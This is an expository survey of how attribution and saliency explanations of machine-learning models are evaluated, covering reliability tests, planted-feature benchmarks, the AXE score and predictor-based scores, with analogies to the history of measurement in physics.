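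Tomsett and colleagues measured inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. In the example, two pictures' ranks for the same explainer have an average squared difference of 0.44, compared with 1.5 for any two ranks in the table, so α is 0.70. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

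The team trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and scored maps for 10,000 test pictures. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), with an edge detector as a control. For one score, they changed the highest-ranked pixels first and counted a large drop in the output as good. For another, they changed the lowest-ranked pixels first and counted a small drop as good. For a third, they changed single pixels and correlated the drops with the attributions.

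The highest α was 0.48, for changing the 100 highest-ranked pixels to the average colour. Without the edge detector it was 0.37, and with random colours as the filler it fell to 0.13. The explainer with the best average score could therefore easily be a poor choice for the next picture. Inter-method correlations averaged between 0.13 and 0.67, depending on the score. The table shows how well pairs of scores agreed on each explainer's maps.

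| Scores compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels and highest-ranked first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Highest-ranked first, with two fillers | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The positive values in the middle row are worse than they look, because two valid scores should correlate negatively. If a map is good, changing its highest-ranked pixels should lower the network's confidence a lot, and changing its lowest-ranked pixels should lower it only a little. The values are probably positive because the network's confidence in some pictures falls whichever pixels change. Such pictures would also raise the inter-method correlations, so high values of these correlations would be poor evidence that a score measures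 faithfulness.

Switching the order of removal also reversed the ranking of the explainers. When the lowest-ranked pixels were changed first, the edge detector was among the best, although it doesn't use the network at all. It gives low ranks to large areas of even colour, and changing those removes little information.

Low inter-rater reliability doesn't necessarily mean the score is flawed. If SHAP is more faithful for ships and the gradient is more faithful for frogs, even a perfect score will rank the two methods differently on different pictures. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the model, the explainer and the score, and they present their results for one network as a warning rather than a general finding.

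In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) repeated the reliability tests on a different kind of score. They arranged four pictures in a square, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. One score, precision, is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two pictures from the class being explained. Other scores also use negative attributions, which should fall on the other two pictures.

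With a ResNet50 network, α for precision was 0.88 when the classes were tabby cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for mosaics drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the smaller VGG11, α stayed below 0.6. The ResNet50 values are much higher than those Tomsett and colleagues reported, but α also depends on which explainers are compared. An explainer that is consistently worse or better than the rest raises α, as the edge detector did. Fresz and colleagues included maps from B-cos, a type of network designed to produce its own explanations, so some of the consistency may come from differences between networks.

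Their most consistent results across explainers came from mosaics containing two dog breeds that the network could hardly tell apart. Some explainers had correlations close to 1 because they did badly on the same mosaics. Fresz and colleagues also point out that an explainer could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel in the right place. Different scores usually ranked the explainers differently, even though most of the scores were reliable individually.

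### A metamorphic test of the scores

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested scores by changing the network or its input. Their software, MetaQuantus, makes minor changes that leave the predicted class the same and disruptive changes that alter it. For pictures, a minor change might add noise of up to 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive change might add noise of up to 1. A good score should barely shift after a minor change and shift a lot after a disruptive one.

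| | Scores before and after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | Should be statistically similar | Each explainer should keep its rank |
| Disruptive change | Should be statistically different | Each explanation should score worse than before |

The software turns each of the four requirements into a number between 0 and 1 and averages the numbers. This is a metamorphic test with the score as the program under test. Two relations require stability and two require change, and the tester can check all four without knowing any correct score.

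Hedström and colleagues tested ten scores on ImageNet. The best averages were 0.698 for pixel flipping, a deletion score, and 0.697 for the weight test. The lowest was 0.480 for faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the attributions of random sets of pixels track the effect of replacing those pixels. After a minor change, explainers kept their rank under this score 33% to 34% of the time, about the same as the 33% expected from shuffling the ranks of three explainers at random.

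The pointing game, which checks whether the brightest pixel lies on the object, had the opposite problem. It hardly reacted to disruption, perhaps because, as Hedström and colleagues suggest, the outlines were often large enough for even a bad map to hit the object. *One Step Further* had the same problem with large bounding boxes.

But the requirement that scores fall after a disruptive change is doubtful for a score that measures faithfulness. A network with scrambled weights still computes something, and an explanation of it can still be correct, as Yona and Greenfeld argued about the weight test. Suppose a score always gives correct explanations 1, and all the explainers being compared are always correct. The score would stay at 1 after every change, so it would get 1 for stability and 0 for reacting to disruption. Its average would be 0.5, lower than the averages of nine of the ten real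 scores.

A worthless score could beat every real score in the ImageNet test. Suppose a score ignores the explanation and returns the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. All explainers would tie, so their ranks would never change, and the probability would nearly always fall after a disruptive change. The score would therefore earn about 1 on three of the four measures. The fourth is an average p-value, which is about 0.5 when noise raises scores as often as it lowers them. The average across all four would be about 0.88.

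Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that reliability doesn't imply validity. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) criticises their results for giving no clear conclusions about two robustness scores, which averaged 0.610 and 0.615 on ImageNet.

### Seventeen explainers ranked by twenty scores

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 explainers using 20 scores. With nine datasets and several types of network, this gave 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the scores were meant to measure faithfulness. The table shows how four explainers ranked on six of these for image inputs.

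| Explainer | Pixel flipping | Insertion | IROF | ROAD | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6 |
| Deep-SHAP | 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 16 |

LRP Attention, which combines attention weights with LRP, came first on pixel flipping and 16th on IROF, although both scores involve removing the parts that an explanation ranks highest. The type of network may partly explain the gap, because attention-based explainers work only on transformers, while the other explainers' ranks also include results from convolutional networks. All three attention-based explainers came 14th or lower on both IROF and sufficiency. LRP is a better example of disagreement between scores because it ran on every type of network. It came first on sufficiency and no higher than 11th on the other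 ten faithfulness scores.

Klein and colleagues also tested how often scores for the same property agreed on an explainer's rank significantly more than random rankings would. The scores did so in a large majority of cases for three versions of SHAP, but in only about 27% for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and a variant of Grad-CAM. At the significance level they used, chance would give about 10%. Scores sometimes agreed that an explainer ranked low. On images, for example, most of the faithfulness scores placed KernelSHAP near the bottom.

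Their remedy is to use many scores and report each explainer's average rank and how much its ranks vary. By this standard, Grad-SHAP was among the best for both faithfulness and robustness. Averaging limits the effect of one unusual score, but it gives extra weight to whatever several scores have in common. At least five of the eleven faithfulness scores remove the highest-ranked parts of the input, so an explainer that suits this test is rewarded at least five times.

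### The sceptical argument

Fresz and colleagues describe the regress directly. Researchers use saliency maps to evaluate models, scores to evaluate the maps, and reliability tests to evaluate the scores. With no ground truth at any level, they write, "the entire framework remains shaky". A sceptic could turn this into an argument against validating explainers at all:

1. To validate an explainer, researchers must know how the model reached its outputs.
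2. They can find this out only by using an explainer.
3. Every validation therefore presupposes another explainer, which itself needs validation.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the difficulty behind premise 1, which is that interpretability researchers can't check their methods against predictions or measurable outcomes as other computational fields can. But the premise is too strong as stated, because Kindermans and colleagues used the shift test to find faults in gradient times input without knowing which pixels the network used. Researchers need to know less to reject an explainer than to confirm one. To confirm that a map is faithful, they need some knowledge of what the network used, since an explainer that turns the network's weights into noise can pass the shift and weight tests.

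Premise 2 is false for some models. Anyone can see which words reach the second stage of the film-review classifier that Ju and colleagues built, and researchers know some of a model's reasons if they planted them. For ordinary models, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, denies that developers have no idea whether explainers identify real causes. He lists several checks they can use. One is to compare LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM with one another, but the sceptic can ask what validated the other explainers.

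Changing the input and observing the output is a better reply. The sceptic may answer, as Ju and colleagues did, that a procedure for turning such changes into measures of importance is itself an explainer. Tan's recent score, from *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, fits this description well. It tests whether a network's predictions and its explanations are sensitive to the same parts of a picture. The procedure hides random parts 5,000 times, builds one map from the changes in the prediction and another from the changes in the explanation, and uses the correlation between the maps as the score. But the map of prediction changes is an attribution, so Tan is using one attribution to judge another.

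Still, as with deletion scores, the change in the output is a measurement and doesn't come from an explainer. Treating the size of that change as importance is an assumption that researchers have to defend, but they can do so without first validating another explainer. Every validation of an explainer for an ordinary model presupposes some view of what we should learn from the explanation, but this is a weaker conclusion than the sceptic's.

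### Gravitational waves and thermometers

Other sciences have had to test instruments without knowing the right reading. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a dispute over gravitational waves. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large metal bars, but other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. A good detector would find any waves that existed, but the detectors were meant to establish whether any did. Collins called this the experimenters' regress and argued that experiments alone could not end it. Critics calibrated their detectors by sending electrical pulses into the bars. Collins replied that this assumed gravitational waves would affect the bars as the pulses did.

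The problem with explainers is closely parallel, because a good explainer highlights what the model used, but researchers want an explainer because they don't know what that is. Planting a feature is like sending a pulse into the bar, since both give a known signal that may differ from the natural one. *Golem AI*, an essay on a personal website, describes a similar regress in AI systems that developers validate against past human decisions, which may have been wrong.

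But researchers know much more about a model than Weber's critics knew about gravitational waves. They can read its weights, run it on any input, and repeat its calculation exactly, so they can agree that a calculation took place even though they may dispute what it means.

The philosopher Hasok Chang gave a more hopeful example in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. Early investigators began with sensations of hot and cold, which gave rough support to simple instruments that showed only whether something had become warmer. Those instruments then helped them find stable reference points, such as boiling water, and correct mistakes of the senses. Each standard let them build a better one, even though none was fully secure at the start.

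In the nineteenth century, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well when he varied the density of the air. He could therefore reject mercury as a precise standard without knowing the true temperature. Reliability tests use the same reasoning. If a trivial change alters how a score ranks explainers, researchers can reject the score without knowing the correct ranking.

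The analogy with thermometers fails in two ways. Thermometers had reference points that anyone could reproduce, such as boiling water, while ordinary models have no explanation that everyone accepts as correct. Different types of thermometer also put most objects in the same order, even when their readings differed. Explainer scores often reverse each other's rankings, so they may be measuring different quantities, and improving the scores may not bring them closer together.

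### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that a score can't measure whether an explanation is accurate until someone decides what the explanation is meant to show about the model. An attribution is a list of numbers, and it doesn't specify how to interpret them. One person may take a high number for "tedious" to mean that the output depends on the word, while another may take it to mean that the word alone is enough for the verdict.

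They break a score down into three components:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model;
- the assessment, which is a rule for judging the model's response to each altered input;
- the aggregation, which combines these judgments into one number.

They call the combination the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness = aggregation of the assessments over all comparisons

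One of their examples has a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity measures an explanation's error in predicting such changes, so lower is better. Here, each comparison removes one feature chosen at random. The assessment is the squared gap between the attribution and the actual drop, negated so that higher is better. The aggregation is the mean.

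An explanation with the attributions (2, 4, 3, 1) misses the four drops by 10, 1, 1 and 0. The squared gaps are 100, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is 25.5.

Comprehensiveness here removes the two features with the highest attributions, which are the second and third for this explanation. The output falls to 5, a drop of 15. Sufficiency keeps only those two features, and the output falls to 7, a drop of 13. Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations of the same output, with the best result in each column in bold:

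| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation wins once, and better measurement can't resolve this disagreement because there is no noise and the calculations are exact. The explanation with zero infidelity is leave-one-out, which wins because the comparisons remove one feature at a time.

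Shanklin and colleagues expressed eight published scores in this form. They consider three reasons why the scores might disagree: researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, the scores may measure the same quantity with different errors, or the scores may fill in an incomplete requirement in different ways. They favour the last reason because the scores are all based on the model's outputs but test different claims. If they are right, the low internal consistency that Tomsett and colleagues found is not necessarily a fault, since scores that test different claims don't have to agree.

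The purpose of the explanation should then determine which score to use. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on credit. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately describe what the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons with a version of SHAP. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and calculates how much each factor, such as credit history, contributes to the gap between the applicant's score and the profile's. The notice to the applicant names the factors that contribute most.

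The notice should help applicants see where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the threshold for approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but its published example uses one with favourable values for every factor.

The purpose gives less guidance when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default, a measure of risk, by 4, only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. SHAP splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the recent applications. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the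 applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one then changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how lenders should treat interactions.

Their account stops the sceptic's regress for scores like these. Once a lender has chosen the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation, anyone with access to the model can calculate the result without trusting an explainer. But the lender still has to justify those choices, and the credit example shows that even a specific legal purpose may not determine them. A company could also describe the purpose in a way that favours its preferred explainer. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to publish their choices and reasons, which would at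 least let others object.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that faithfulness is well defined as how well an explanation fits a model. They consider causal explanations of a network's internal mechanisms, which contain more definite claims than a list of attributions. Shanklin and colleagues allow only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs, so the scores they examined unsurprisingly share an output-based concept of faithfulness. A loan applicant can use such comparisons to find out which entry to correct, but a developer who wants to know whether a network recognised two pictures through the same internal mechanism needs evidence from inside the network.

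## References from outside: planted features and predictions from explanations

A tester who knows what a model relies on can check an explanation directly. The backdoor patches on altered photographs provided this knowledge, and researchers have also planted cues in backgrounds, sentences and logical formulas. For models without planted cues, some researchers instead test whether an explanation contains enough information to predict the model's output.

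### Networks with known bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To confirm that the network had learned the backgrounds, they showed it skies and forests without animals, and it gave the matching answer 97% of the time. They then compared maps from 15 explainers with a mask that assigned all importance to the background. For 13 explainers, the average structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

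With a more lenient mask, all 15 explainers scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and one SmoothGrad variant rose from 0.075 to 0.98. However, the team made this mask by weighting the background with the explainer's own map of the same background without an animal, so each explainer was scored partly against its own output. A high score with this mask usefully shows that adding the animal hardly changed the map, but it doesn't show that the map was right about the background.

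The 97% result shows that the background was enough for the network, but the network may also have used the animals. To find out whether it did, a tester would have to make the two cues conflict, as He and colleagues did by placing cats on the coast.

For another bug, the team flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. They compared maps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the correct label and one with the wrong label. The maps were similar, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could hardly use them to find mislabelled pictures. But the maps may still have been faithful, because both networks could have relied on the dog in a picture even if one of them classified it as a bird.

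The team also gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps resembled those of a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.70, but the correlation between the pixel rankings was very close to zero. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily miss this difference.

Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw each classifier's predictions alongside gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. The median ratings for a normal classifier were 4, 4 and 3, depending on the explainer. For one trained to rely on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that this classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected classifiers with other bugs more firmly,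 mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

### Words planted in film reviews

Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could help a classifier predict them, and then planted a cue to each label. In one version they added a single word, such as "excellent" or "awful", at the beginning or end. In another they added a sentence, such as "A total waste of time." In a third they replaced common words throughout the review, so that, for example, every article became "a" under one label and "the" under the other.

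The table gives each explainer's precision. If a review contains five planted words, precision is the share of those words that the explainer ranks in its top five.

| Explainer | Single word | Sentence | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
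| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Most explainers found nearly all the single words, but all of them did worse on sentences and replacements. Some of that drop may come from the answer key. A classifier that looks for "waste" doesn't need the rest of "A total waste of time", yet an explainer loses precision for ranking "a" and "of" low. The replacements repeat the same cue several times in a review, so the classifier might use only one occurrence. The repetition also explains why leave-one-out did so badly, since that method underrates words that can stand in for one another.

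The results also depended on whether both labels had a cue. When Zhou and Shah planted sentences under only one label, the precision of the beam search rose from 0.67 to 0.92. In that case, deleting the planted sentence leaves a text that looks like an ordinary example of the other label, so the output changes sharply. When both labels have a cue, deleting it leaves a text unlike any in the training data. For single words, planting the cue under only one label lowered the gradient's precision from 0.91 to 0.51.

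### Why an explainer can't optimise for a planted answer

Zhou and Shah point out that in an ordinary test of a classifier, the tester has the correct label and the classifier does not. Deletion scores give the tester no such advantage, because an explainer has the model and the input and can calculate everything the tester will calculate. Zhou and Shah's beam search could therefore maximise such a score directly. With planted words, the tester again has information that the explainer can't access directly, so an explainer can do well only by identifying what the model uses or by guessing.

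Planted features may be easier to guess than they seem. If testers always plant a word at the beginning or end of a review, a developer can build an explainer that favours those positions. Testers can prevent this only as long as they keep varying what they plant.

Zhou and Shah concede that testers can use only the kinds of reason they can induce in a model. A word or a background is easy to plant, but nobody knows how to plant whatever a large network uses to recognise sarcasm. Attributions also can't show some simple reasons. When only one label has a cue, the classifier can recognise the other label by the cue's absence, and an attribution can't give a score to a word that isn't there. Zhou and Shah left texts without the cue out of their scores.

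There is also little reason to expect good results to carry over to ordinary models. Leave-one-out had perfect precision for single words but only 0.40 for replacements, so its success did not carry over even to another planted cue in the same reviews.

In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) planted more complicated reasons by training networks on logical formulas. In the simplest version, each input has eight binary values. Two go into an AND gate, two into an OR gate and two into an XOR gate, which returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. A final gate combines the three results into the label, and the last two values have no effect. Because there are only 256 possible inputs, they could work out which values would settle the label in each case. They focused on networks that classified every test input correctly, and counted an explanation as wrong if it ranked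 a necessary value below one that had no effect. All 12 explainers made this mistake on some inputs.

### Predicting a model's output from similar cases

Planting a cue changes the model, so it can't be used to check explanations of a model that is already in use. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score for such models, called AXE, and base it on three principles:

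- **Local contextualisation:** a score should not always prefer the same explanation for different inputs. Testers break this rule when they use a linear model's coefficients as the answer key for every row.
- **Model relativism:** a score should not always prefer the same explanation for different models. Testers break this rule when they treat a box around the dog as correct for every network.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** a score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Deletion scores often do.

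AXE measures how well the columns that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output:

1. Take one row of the data and keep only the n columns that its explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k other rows that are most similar in those columns.
3. Predict that the model gives this row the same output as it gives most of those k rows.
4. Repeat this for every row, using the columns from that row's own explanation. The score is the share of correct predictions.

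Suppose a model flags a loan application if and only if the applicant has made late payments. The made-up data below also include two columns that the model ignores.

| Applicant | Late payments | High card use | Short credit history | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no |
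| 6 | no | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | yes | no | no |

Let n be 1 and k be 3. An explainer that always names late payments scores 8 out of 8, since applicants with the same payment record always get the same result. One that always names card use scores 6 out of 8. It fails for applicant 4, because the three others with low card use were not flagged, and for applicant 8, because the three others with high card use were flagged.

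Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models whose bias was hidden using an attack devised by Slack and colleagues. The models decide by race or gender on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so those explainers attribute the decisions to a harmless column. For ten such models, the team wrote competing explanations by hand and scored them with AXE. The explanation that named race or gender always scored highest, with at least 0.955, while explanations that named a harmless decoy scored at most 0.765.

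They also tried two perturbation scores. The score that alters the columns an explanation ranks highest failed for three of the ten models, and the score that alters the lowest-ranked columns failed for seven. Rawal and colleagues explain in their later paper that the models' trick for producing misleading explanations also produces misleading scores. AXE avoids this problem because it never runs the model on an artificial input.

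These are good results, but they come from tests with a planted answer. The researchers knew each model relied on a single column, and that column predicted the output far better than the decoys did.

AXE also doesn't fully meet the principle of model relativism, because it calculates scores using only the data, the model's outputs and the explanations. If two models give the same output for every row but rely on different columns, any explanation gets the same score for both, even if the explanation is true of only one model.

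An explainer can even get a perfect score without ever naming the column the model uses. In the loan example, suppose it names a short credit history for applicants 4 and 8 and card use for everyone else. For each applicant, at least two of the three most similar rows have the right output, so this explainer also scores 8 out of 8. A developer could produce these explanations by running AXE on the two irrelevant columns and returning whichever one gives the right prediction.

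### Turning an explanation into a predictor

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use the explanation to rebuild the model's predictions. They start with a curve for each feature that gives the effect of each of its values. Two of the methods they test already produce such curves. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when every row is given the same value of the feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in the prediction over narrow ranges of the feature. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer bin the rows by the feature's value and average the attributions in each bin.

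They predict the output for a new row by reading off each curve at the row's value and adding up the results:

g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

They make the curves from one part of the data and test the predictor on the rest. They score it with R², the same measure as the variance explained for translations of a model's activations. R² is below 0 when a predictor does worse than always guessing the average. The table gives scores averaged over 13 real datasets and four types of model.

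| | SHAP | ALE | PDP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves added up as they are | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Values within each curve shuffled | −0.42 | −0.74 | −0.65 | −0.22 |
| Each curve multiplied by a fitted weight | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Shuffling the curves ruined the predictions, which confirms that the score depends on what the explanation contains. Selbæk and Hammer also tested other scores by checking whether they rated an intact explanation better than a damaged one. Faithfulness correlation did so in 98% of cases and their own score in 97%. Infidelity usually rated the shuffled curves better than the intact ones. The researchers acknowledge that the test may favour some scores, because they damaged the curves and not the original attributions.

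### Whether anything in the evaluation is circular

Selbæk and Hammer argue that "nothing about the evaluation is circular" because the explainer never sees the test data. Holding out the test data does remove one kind of circularity, since an explainer can't score well just by memorising the outputs for the rows it has seen. But the tester also needs a rule for turning an explanation into a predictor, and holding out data doesn't justify that rule.

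XOR shows how much can depend on the rule. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The average output is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when only one input is known, so whichever input is revealed second gets all the credit. SHAP averages over both orders and therefore splits the credit equally.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
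|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

When x₁ is 0, its SHAP value is −0.25 half the time and 0.25 the other half, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 when x₁ is 1, and for both values of x₂. Both curves are therefore flat, the predictor always returns 0.5, and R² is 0, although every SHAP value is correct.

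Another rule would be to calculate the SHAP values for each new row and add them to the average output. This gives an R² of 1 for any model, because SHAP values always add up to the difference between the output and the average. Invented attributions with the same totals would score just as well. Selbæk and Hammer warn against a similar rule that averages the totals of nearby rows, because it ignores how the credit is divided among the features.

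Their results for LIME also depend heavily on the rule. LIME scored 0.54 when they added up the curves and 0.76 when they fitted a weight to each one. It scored 0.46 when they combined LIME's local linear models instead of the curves. Fitted weights also reduced SHAP's lead over LIME from 0.26 to 0.06.

The rule can also affect which method wins. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves approximates the model better than the sum of the PDP curves. This gives PDP much the same built-in advantage that leave-one-out has on deletion rank correlation. As expected, PDP beat SHAP on all five artificial datasets with independent features, though by only 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features were related, SHAP beat PDP on 12 of 13.

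Selbæk and Hammer accept that adding up curves is a choice, and that it can't reward an explanation for describing interactions. They defend it by arguing that a more flexible learner might discover patterns that aren't in the explanation, and the explanation would get credit for them. The tester therefore has to choose between a fixed rule, which penalises explanations that don't fit it, and a flexible one, which makes it hard to tell what came from the explanation.

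Even the fixed rule gets much of its accuracy from something other than the explanations. As a control, the team made curves from the model's average output in each bin, without using an explanation. With fitted weights, these curves scored 0.78, close to the 0.81 for PDP and ALE and the 0.82 for SHAP. The paper says that the control scored lower than every explanation method, but LIME scored 0.76 with fitted weights, which is below the control.

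### Explanations that give away the answer

Anyone who sees a SHAP value of −0.25 for XOR knows that the output is 0, even without knowing x₁ or x₂. If a false explainer gave the same scores to two inputs that the model ignores, a learner trained to predict the output from the scores would still be right every time.

Explainers can learn on their own to encode the label in their choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined methods that jointly train one network to select a few features of the input and another to predict the label from that selection. On handwritten digits, the pair reached 96% accuracy using a single pixel per picture. The first network had recognised the digit itself and passed on the answer through the position of the pixel it chose. For example, a pixel in the top left corner could stand for "seven". Jethani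 and colleagues prove that one feature is enough for such a code if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels.

The selection can also leave out a feature that affects every case. Suppose a heart test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray matters more for a patient's prognosis. The first network can select the relevant scan and omit the heart test, and the prediction is still accurate because the second network can infer the test result from which scan it received.

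Some researchers test explanations by training a new network on only the selected features. This doesn't expose an explainer that encodes the label in its choice of features, since the new network can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with randomly hidden features. EVAL-X learns to predict the label from the visible values but isn't trained on the explainer's selections, so it can't predict a handwritten digit from an arbitrary pixel the explainer uses to signal it.

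Hsia and colleagues found a way around this by choosing words that pointed to the label they wanted to pass on, so the evaluator could recover the label without a code. With ten words per film review, the evaluator recovered up to 83.7% of the labels, and the test did not flag the explanations as encoded. The misleading explainer in the loan example works the same way, choosing whichever irrelevant column points to the right output.

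Schwenke and Atzmueller found signs of encoding in ordinary explainers that nobody had trained to encode. They hid the values that an explainer scored lowest and trained a new network on the rest. The new networks were often more accurate than they could have been by logical deduction from the remaining values. Good statistical guessing could explain much of the extra accuracy when the final gate was AND or OR, but not when it was XOR.

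In some pairs of inputs, the visible values that could affect the label were identical, yet the new network correctly gave the two inputs different labels. The only other differences were in the values that had no effect, including which of them were hidden. The explainer had seen the whole input when it ranked the values, so its ranking could carry information about the label. Rankings from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP rarely carried such information on the simpler formulas. On the hardest formula, which had XOR as its final gate and four possible values per input, every explainer's rankings did so consistently. Schwenke and Atzmueller could not determine the cause.

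AXE and the method of adding up curves offer some protection, because neither trains a learner on the explainer's rankings. But both can give a high score to an explanation that names the wrong feature. If two columns always contain the same values, moving the whole curve from one to the other leaves every prediction unchanged. To find out which explanation is right, a tester would have to run the model on inputs where the columns differ, or inspect how it uses each one.
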